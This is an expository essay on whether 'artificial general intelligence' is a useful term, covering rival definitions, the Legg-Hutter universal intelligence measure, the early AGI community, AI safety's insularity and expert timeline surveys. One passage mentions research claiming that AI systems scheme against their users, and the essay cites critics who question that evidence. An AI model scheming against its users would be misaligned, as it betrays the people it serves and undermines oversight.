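# Is "artificial general intelligence" a useful term, and who counts as an expert on it?

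## What the term means and what it is used for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose abilities roughly match a human's in breadth and level. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is designed for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example of phone dictation software, which can transcribe a sentence but cannot answer it intelligently.

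The founders of AI research wanted to build machines with general intelligence. Herbert Simon, one of them, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In the decades that followed only narrow systems worked, and around the turn of the century a small group of researchers adopted the name AGI to revive the original goal. The term now appears in the mission statement of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and in the British government's National AI Strategy. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a case that depended partly on whether the model GPT-4 was an "AGI algorithm". The field does not agree on what the term means, though Mitchell writes that anyone who saw how widely it is used could be forgiven for thinking otherwise. She quotes one practitioner who put even odds on AGI by 2028 and another who thought people should be embarrassed to use the term.

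### Generality and performance

"As capable as a person" combines two things that researchers distinguish: generality, or how many kinds of task a system can do, and performance, or how well it does each of them. A pocket calculator has superb performance but almost no generality. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), remark that a person trying to pass for a calculator would fail because of the long delays before each answer. ChatGPT in 2023 had much more generality, since it would attempt a poem, a recipe or a summary of a contract, but a professional would have done most of these better. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put it at the lowest level of their scale of AGI. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, they judged it "equal to or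 somewhat better than an unskilled human" over a wide range of nonphysical tasks.

Generality is hard to separate from performance. Morris and colleagues define generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025), so how general a system is depends on where the threshold is set. The ChatGPT of 2023 is broad if the threshold is the performance of an unskilled adult, but rather narrow if it is that of a professional. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise a different complaint in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such classification schemes, they propose five levels of breadth, whereas Morris and colleagues allow only two, narrow and general.

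### Four families of definition

Most people who define AGI want it broad and want it good. They part company over what to measure.

OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it adopted in 2018, gives an economic definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify how the systems work internally. Applying it requires finding out which work machines do better than people and what share of the economy that work makes up. Mitchell points out that the word "most" leaves room to exclude jobs that need physical skill, which robots will probably not master for some time.

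A cognitive definition of AGI uses the abilities of the human mind as its standard. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind whom Mitchell quotes, expects an AGI to do "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), researchers at his company, propose ten faculties to assess, including memory, attention, learning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They argue that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. According to Mitchell, researchers restricted the definition to cognitive tasks only later, after finding it much easier to build a machine that wins at chess than one that folds laundry.

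François Chollet, an AI researcher, distrusts counting tasks as a measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data can train a system to be skilled at as many tasks as he likes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far it had to generalise from that practice. Suppose two chess programs began with the same knowledge and are now equally strong, but one needed a thousand games to get there and the other a hundred million. On Chollet's account, the first is more intelligent. His formula gives a quantity but no threshold, so it becomes a definition of AGI only when someone adds a benchmark. Chollet chooses to compare machines with people, starting from similar built-in knowledge.

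The oldest of these definitions is also the most demanding. Pennachin and Goertzel require a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". A tool that did every job on request but had no concerns of its own would not qualify.

### One system, several answers

Suppose a company sells an office system that drafts contracts, keeps accounts, writes software and reads medical scans, all better than the people who now do these jobs. It can work on an assignment for weeks without supervision. When the assignment ends, it forgets everything and does nothing until it gets another. To teach it a new trade, the company must retrain it on millions of examples, whereas a human recruit would need a few months.

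A machine that outperforms people at desk work but cannot form lasting memories or learn on the job would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI if desk work makes up most paid work. The same machine would not meet that definition in a country where most paid work is farming and building. It would not meet Hassabis's definition, because people can form lasting memories and learn on the job. Chollet would rate it highly skilled but not very intelligent, and Pennachin and Goertzel would not consider it an autonomous mind.

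Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried something similar on a real claim, namely that current generative systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up under definitions that score task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological testing or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how far machines had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and the benchmark results are now out of date, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence. The definitions still measure different things, however, so better data on one of them will not produce agreement with the others.

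The difference hardly shows in people, because their abilities tend to come together. Someone who does well on one set of cognitive questions tends to do well on others, and a person who could hold down most jobs can also remember last week and pick up a card game. An AI system can have some of these abilities without the others, because its abilities are jagged, meaning far above people's at some tasks and below them at others that people find easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence next to "holes" of high error, and notes that a small change of phrasing can move a system from one to the other. It also cites a field experiment in which AI help substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same.

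Other comparisons show the unevenness on a larger scale. In the results that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects, AI passes the expert baseline at diagnosing published medical cases and answering graduate-level science questions, while people remain far better than robots at household chores. (The medical result comes from a vendor's preprint, and the physicians in it were generalists who worked without a search engine.) *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that AI also fails differently from people. A student who gets a bad mark notices and works harder. In the paper's example, an AI agent playing a chess endgame had feedback and tools but did not correct itself in that way. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system uses its strengths to get around what it cannot do, and warns that observers mistake the result for breadth.

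### What people do with the word

Whether any of this matters depends on what someone wants the word for. It has four main jobs.

One use of the term is to set a research goal, where some vagueness is tolerable and perhaps even healthy. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a volume on the foundations of AGI, treat the exact definition as part of what the field studies. Forecasts need a more precise definition. If one respondent pictures an economy run by machines and another pictures a chatbot that can pass any exam, the average of their dates is not a forecast of either event.

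The term can also trigger an obligation, and then someone has to judge whether the condition holds. In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Applying that trigger requires a definition of AGI, a forecast, and a person with the authority to make it. Regulators face the same difficulty. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a rule to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

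Lastly, the term is supposed to inform the public. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complains in the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that people have to sort through marketing, science fiction and actual science, and that talk of imminent AGI could distract from what AI is already doing to society.

A term is useful if it does its job better than the available alternatives. This standard is easier for "artificial general intelligence" to meet than a demand for precision, because the alternatives have faults too. "High-level machine intelligence", the phrase in many expert surveys, means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a very powerful system could fail to qualify because of a single occupation. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society as much as farming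 or industry did, which people may not be able to confirm until well afterwards. A test score is exact, but developers can train for the test. The standard is stricter in one respect, because the term has to be judged separately for each use, and one that inspires researchers may be a poor choice for a contract.

### Why dispute does not settle it

*Essentially Contested Concepts*, by the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), gives a reason to be careful about concluding that the term AGI is empty because people disagree over it. Gallie argued that there are concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses"; art and democracy are the standard examples. No argument resolves these disputes, yet they are genuine, and each side has respectable reasons and evidence. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) retells Gallie's illustration of a sport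 in which every team's supporters insist that their own team shows what the game truly is. They argue with evidence and passion but seldom agree. People still use the word "democracy" despite such disputes, and would be worse off without it.

AGI partly fits Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. Aguilera Briones notes that calling something intelligent praises it as well as describing it, that the concept has many components, and that the rival parties know they disagree. Gallie also required the disputants to recognise a common exemplar, an original case that they all claim to follow, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Pennachin and Goertzel themselves thought human intelligence "not all that general", and the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence,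 artificial or natural. If Gopnik is right, the term refers to nothing, which is a worse problem than having a contested meaning.

Even if the fit is only partial, more benchmark results should not be expected to end the argument. The term can still work in some settings, such as a contract whose parties agree on a meaning for their own purposes.

### Who counts as an expert

Laypeople usually turn to experts to settle disputes they cannot judge themselves, which raises the question of what an expert is. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it competently without being able to do it. Collins himself is an example of the second kind. After years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, he could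 discuss the subject well enough to pass for one of them, as American Scientist's review of the pair's later book explains, but he could not run the experiments or work through the mathematics. People who have read the literature but don't know which parts insiders take seriously rank lower, and people with what Collins and Evans call beer-mat knowledge, such as how a bishop moves in chess, rank lower still.

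A reviewer for Physics World thought Collins and Evans overvalued the ability to talk about a field. He would sooner trust a physicist from another specialty to referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who had learned to talk about the subject. Collins and Evans call what such a physicist brings "referred expertise", but the reviewer found the idea undeveloped.

Nobody has built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, so all expertise on it comes from related fields, and the definition determines which fields are relevant. Labour economists know about the replacement of workers, psychologists know how to test memory and attention, and machine-learning engineers know how much data a model needs to learn a skill. Mitchell found that AI practitioners and people who study human and animal cognition hold starkly different views of what intelligence is, so choosing to survey only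 one of these groups already favours one view.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot check the substance of their dispute. He defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, and he distinguishes this from having a reputation for expertise. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests, and track record.

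Arguments are of limited help to outsiders because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only insiders can tell whether they are true. Outsiders can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not, but this sign is unreliable because a practised debater can fake it.

Agreement counts only so far as the experts reach their views independently. Suppose expert X believes some claim H, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds weight only if

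P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y repeats what X says four times in five whether or not X is right, Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right, and neither is the agreement of a thousand others who do the same. If Y agrees four times in five when X is right but only twice in five when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right. Goldman thinks that people in one discipline very often share a common influence, so the number of AI researchers who hold a view is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Credentials have a similar weakness, because they record the agreement of whoever awarded them.

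Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias can also have sources other than money, and a whole discipline may exaggerate its results to attract funds, leaving the layperson no unbiased insider to ask. Both worries apply to AGI, since several of the most quoted definitions come from companies trying to build it.

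Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Laypeople can sometimes check a prediction later even if only experts can assess it now. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on that day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such things right must know something about the subject. Later philosophers have objected that laypeople need some of the expertise they lack to use the five criteria well. Track records are also harder to judge for AGI, because a prediction of AGI by 2028 can be checked in 2028 only if people agree by then on what counts as AGI. Some older predictions were easier to check. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting within eight years a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell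 a joke, have a fight". Anyone could see in 1978 that no such machine existed.

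## The researchers who adopted the name

Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI with Cassio Pennachin, told Luke Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that around the year 2000 many AI researchers still wanted to build machines with general intelligence, but few said so to their colleagues. Some even had projects under way, he said, but kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations.

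Those who did write about the aim had no agreed name for it. John McCarthy, Nils Nilsson and a few others had published articles on "human-level AI", and the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred "strong AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he disliked Kurzweil's phrase because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built something like Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer. He also objected that philosophers used "strong AI" for the idea, which he attributes to John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

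### The search for a name

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of came from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races that he prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He meant AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

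Gubrud used "general" to mean that no job in a mine, a factory or an army would still need a human brain. The machines didn't have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He cared about replacement because people slow down preparations for war. They get tired, go home to rest and are reluctant to fight without a good reason, whereas a war machine that ran without them could act immediately. His definition is close to the economic one that OpenAI adopted two decades later, and very different from Pennachin and Goertzel's idea of a program with its own worries and feelings. Gubrud also doubted that AI would ever be equivalent to human intelligence, and expected it to develop "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

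Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years after he had begun using the same words. He got them from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him. Around 2002 Goertzel and Pennachin were collecting chapters from people with ambitious AI projects, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew that this would annoy people, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own way, so he emailed friends for other ideas and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the phrase lacked pizazz but had nothing better. He liked its echo of the g factor, the statistical tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. He was less happy with the individual words. No real system will ever be totally general, he writes, and outside abstract mathematics nobody is quite sure what intelligence means. Springer eventually published the book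 under Legg's title. (Goertzel dates it to 2005; the usual date is 2007.)

Goertzel says openly that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects, though he also hoped to encourage other people's. In 2005 he asked Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, to help him raise funds, arguing that an AGI could solve the biology of life extension. Klein struggled to find investors and decided that the subject needed a higher profile first. In 2006 the two men held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and Klein paid for most of it. The first full AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became an annual event. Pei Wang took charge of a journal.

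The conferences were open to every approach. Earlier writers on human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to a particular method, whereas Goertzel wanted logicians, neuroscientists and roboticists to share a goal and argue about how to reach it. The name suited this purpose because researchers could use it to state their goal and find others to talk to without committing themselves to a method or a precise end point, or agreeing on what "general" meant.

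### Self-appointed experts

Critics often complain that these researchers, and people who talk about AGI today, appointed themselves experts on something that did not exist and had little theory or engineering to show for it. The complaint has no single source, but the best evidence of the mainstream view in the 2000s comes from Goertzel, one of the researchers it was aimed at. He told Muehlhauser that many researchers were ashamed to admit an interest in AGI to their peers, and he advised anyone founding a field to expect to be called foolish, sometimes by people they respect.

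Academics have been blunter about AI safety, a neighbouring field whose members worry about what very capable AI might do. In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on alignment (getting AI to act in accordance with human values) as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

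A more recent version of the complaint comes from a group of researchers, quoted in Transformer, who examined claims that AI systems scheme against their users. They observe that most of the papers making these claims come from a small set of overlapping authors in a close community that has long argued AGI may be near, and that this creates a constant risk of groupthink. They take scheming seriously as a danger and want better evidence for it.

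The first AGI researchers did appoint themselves. Goertzel edited the book, recruited the workshop's speakers from his small social network, and chaired the conference series. This is not very damaging, because nobody had built an AGI, so nobody was in a position to decide who was an expert on it. Some participants had also earned reputations elsewhere. Paul Rosenbloom, a regular at the conferences, had worked with founders of the traditional American AI field, and Goertzel's co-authors on an article in *AI Magazine* included people from IBM. The more serious part of the charge is that the community had produced no results, and its theory and its engineering need separate answers.

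### The universal intelligence measure

The community's best-known piece of theory is a definition of intelligence by Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had a paper in the first AGI book. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed the definitions that psychologists had proposed and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

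Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent, π, can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Chess can be an environment too, with a reward for winning.

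V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in one environment over unlimited time. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total can never exceed 1, so that no single environment can swamp the others. E contains every such environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, including those that involve chance, provided a computer could calculate the odds. Σ means adding up the results, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

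The remaining term is the weight, 2^(−K(μ)), which makes simple environments count for more than complex ones. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity despite its length, because a short program can print it in a loop. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because a program that describes it more or less has to write it out.

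Legg and Hutter needed some weighting because they could not treat an infinite number of environments equally. They chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that gives 58 as the next number fits the first four equally well. Examiners mark 10 as correct, which suggests that they regard a preference for simple patterns as part of intelligence. An agent with this preference will do well on average when simple environments carry more weight.

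Three environments show how the sum works. The first two are adapted from Legg and Hutter. In the alternation game, the agent chooses up or down, and on move k it earns 2^(−k) if its choice differs from the one before. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward and earn 2^(−k) on the next move as it slides down. The third environment is chess, with a reward of 1 for a player who always wins. Suppose the shortest programs for the three are 3, 5 and 10 bits long (real ones would be longer). A chess specialist always chooses up in the alternation game and always rests in the slide game. A generalist plays both simple games perfectly from the start but never wins at chess.

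| Environment | Program length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results gives the specialist a score of about 0.003 and the generalist about 0.073, some 25 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The effect is far stronger for environments that take longer programs to describe. If chess took 500 bits to describe, perfect play would add to the score a number that starts with about 150 zeros after the decimal point.

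Nobody can calculate an agent's true score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for computing K. To check whether a 40-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, someone would have to run all the shorter programs to see whether any gives the same result. Some of those programs will keep running, and no general method can tell in every case whether a program will eventually stop. The search might therefore never finish, so a shorter description could still exist.

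The measure derives from AIXI, a theoretical machine that Hutter had defined earlier, which is the agent with the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It calculates how much reward each course of action would bring across all of them, takes the best next step, observes the result and repeats the process. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires the same incomputable weights. Hutter proved that it eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent could do so.

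Critics have focused on the weights. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and in a language with a single command for "set up a game of chess", chess would be among the simplest environments. Legg and Hutter reply that changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But even a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 2^100. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a survey from inside the AGI field, points out that the right choice of language can make any software agent count as optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

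Legg later helped turn the definition into a runnable test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated environments by writing random programs in a language with only a few commands. A random process produces short programs more often than long ones, so simpler environments carried more weight without anyone having to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and they reversed the sign of the rewards in half of the trials so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They compared several learning programs with a prototype of the test. They conceded that the choice of language matters for any agent weaker than AIXI. They thought a language that resembled the real world would give more realistic results but would be much harder to develop.

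So the researchers did have a concrete theory, and it was more exact than most of the definitions in use today. But it doesn't help us decide whether a machine has become as capable as a person, because nobody knows how a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspected that the score might not be especially high, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. The theory also gives engineers no guidance on what to build.

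### OpenCog

Goertzel's own attempt to build an AGI was OpenCog, an open-source project whose current version is called Hyperon. Bennett describes Hyperon as a combination of neural networks, a logic that reasons with probabilities, and a large graph that stores knowledge. In a design like this, a neural network might classify a camera image as probably showing a dog. The system would add that result to the graph, alongside the information already stored there about dogs, and use the logic to estimate how likely the animal was to bite.

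Bennett explains why such hybrids are attractive. Methods that search through possibilities step by step give exact answers that people can check, but they become slow when there are too many possibilities. Neural networks handle messy data but make mistakes that are hard to trace. A hybrid could use each method where it works best, if its designers can get the parts to work together. Bennett warns that hybrids built without a guiding theory can end up ad hoc.

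The results so far are modest. In 2013 Goertzel, then chairman of the OpenCog Foundation, told Muehlhauser that AGI research had not yet had a "dramatic success", only diverse smaller ones. Twelve years later Bennett, who is sympathetic to the project, still wrote mainly about its promise. He credited other systems with beating the world champion at Go, predicting the shapes of proteins, and writing essays and code. He described Hyperon's design as flexible but named no comparable achievement for it.

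This comparison is not entirely fair, because Goertzel and Klein had trouble raising money, while the companies behind those other systems could fill data centres with chips. The hardware also suited those companies' methods better. Graphics processors, which chip makers had developed for computer games, are very good at the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need but much less suited to step-by-step search. OpenCog might have gone further with a comparable budget. But its backers asked to be judged as engineers, and on engineering the critics have the stronger case.

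### What large language models owed to AGI research

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, developed independently of OpenCog and AIXI. According to Transformer, academic researchers introduced artificial neural networks and formalised the main methods for training them. Google introduced a network design, also called the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model in 2018. Bennett attributes the progress since then largely to bigger models, more data and faster hardware.

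AIXI resembles a language model in that both predict what comes next. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones, while a language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Researchers have long connected good prediction with compression, which means finding short descriptions. But developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit a large body of text, without searching through programs or measuring their length. AIXI's influence is clearer in AI testing, since Bennett traces Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning back to Legg and Hutter's.

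Legg's career is the best evidence against the charge that these people had nothing to show. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and gave it as his affiliation on the 2011 paper with Veness. DeepMind went on to build AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. According to Transformer, it was also among the places that gave researchers interested in highly intelligent AI more money and freedom in the early 2010s than a university could. Mainstream researchers might have dismissed Legg as a self-appointed expert, but he turned out to be good at choosing an ambitious goal and helping to organise people to pursue it.

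His career supports the community's aim better than its theories. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks, and people could judge its success by whether it won, without a universal measure of intelligence. One founder's great success is also weak evidence that everyone else who attended the conferences was competent. Goertzel believes that his efforts had a serious impact but admits that he can't assess it, since nobody knows how AI would have developed without them. The community's influence is easiest to establish for the term itself, which OpenAI adopted for its own mission.

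### How people earn standing in AI safety

People in AI safety also built their own institutions outside the universities, with much more money. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how this community produces and spreads its ideas in four settings: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups had formed around AGI, the risk of human extinction, effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (concern for the distant future).

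Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group on the dangers of superintelligence and starts following online debates about it. The student decides to make a career of reducing the danger, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the forums at night. Eventually the student realises that the same community is shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Nobody outside the community has to approve of its claims at any point in this story.

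Transformer, whose main funder is also a large funder of AI safety, describes how people get into the field. To join the Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, a newcomer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors, is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Much of the field's money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI.

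Funders can also influence which topics look important. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a neural network do) "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If a few donors and senior researchers decide who gets trained and hired, the newcomers' agreement with them is weak evidence, for the reason Goldman gave about people who share an influence.

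Members of the community have a practical defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT. Personal trust saves time too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said that he has to vet a stranger from the internet but can just message someone he knows. These are good reasons to publish on a forum first, but weaker reasons never to submit the work to outsiders. Krueger found that some researchers avoided the usual conferences because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

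*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to the study by Ahmed and colleagues. It accepts most of the study's findings, including that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a small group has a large influence on policy, but criticizes it for setting no minimum standards for research. The paper proposes a written code under which researchers would share their materials publicly, document how they reached their results, and disclose what they found when they tried to break their own systems. Outsiders could then check a claim without trusting whoever made it. This would help more with experiments than with forecasts about AGI, where there may be nothing to inspect except the forecaster's reasoning.

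Mainstream AI researchers are not necessarily better judges. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 63 per cent of AI experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Fifty-eight per cent were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Experts who knew such concepts tended to be more concerned about risk, and the paper suggests that sceptics may not have read the literature. But a researcher who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it, so the scepticism may have come first.

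## How surveys choose their experts

Anyone who surveys experts about AGI has to decide who the experts are and what to ask them, and both decisions can change the answer by decades. In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting there that founded AI research. The audience included every surviving participant of that meeting and a group of graduate students funded by the US military. When the organisers asked for the earliest date by which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 100 of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Three years later a team that included Ben Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the annual AGI conference, and they gave even odds that a machine would do Nobel-level research by 2045.

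*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of both polls. The AGI enthusiasts were more optimistic, but they answered a different and probably easier question, since a machine might do prize-winning chemistry without simulating every aspect of the human mind. The polls therefore don't show how much of the gap came from who was asked and how much from the wording of the question.

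### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, kept the wording fixed and varied the people. In 2012 and 2013 they sent one short questionnaire to four groups:

- people who had attended a conference of Müller's on the philosophy and theory of AI, most of whom did no technical work and many of whom doubted claims of easy progress
- participants in two AGI conferences at Oxford, most of whom did technical work
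- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers
- the hundred most cited living authors in AI

Müller and Bostrom avoided asking about AGI by name because they thought existing terms, including "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions, and that "human-level intelligence" would provoke resistance. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead, for a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One recipient complained of not knowing what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later wished they had also explained "most professions". A machine that could do thousands of rare desk jobs but couldn't cook, clean or drive might qualify if every profession counts equally, but fail if professions are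 weighted by how many people they employ.

Their decision is evidence against using the term AGI in surveys. The term was vague, but it had also become identified with a small movement, and they feared that it would bias the answers.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Even chance of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
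| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The years and percentages in the table are medians, so half the respondents gave a lower figure and half a higher one. The AGI participants made up a fifth of the people invited but 42 per cent of those who answered, perhaps because many knew the organisers and cared about the subject. Their median was 2040, the same as the overall median. Without them, the overall median would have been between 2048 and 2050.

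A shift of eight or ten years is small compared with the disagreement inside each group. The most cited authors gave an average year of 2072 for an even chance of HLMI, 22 years after their median, because some of them gave very late dates. The choice of group mattered more for predictions about what would follow HLMI. The typical AGI participant gave a 90 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the typical highly cited author gave 50 per cent. On average, the AGI participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 per cent and the most cited authors put it at 8 per cent.

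Some experts refused to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a main speaker at Müller's conference, replied that even formulating such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". To check whether people like him had skewed the results by not answering, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email, and three answered. The two highly cited authors among them expected HLMI sooner than their colleagues did, but three answers are too few to show whether the results were skewed, and someone who thinks the question is confused has no date to give. Respondents could also click "never", and 28 did so when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90 per cent likely. The medians exclude those answers.

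### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI far beyond human ability. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to relying on such surveys and then ran his own, which AI Impacts summarises in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives to people who have made significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The question was when we would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose "never".

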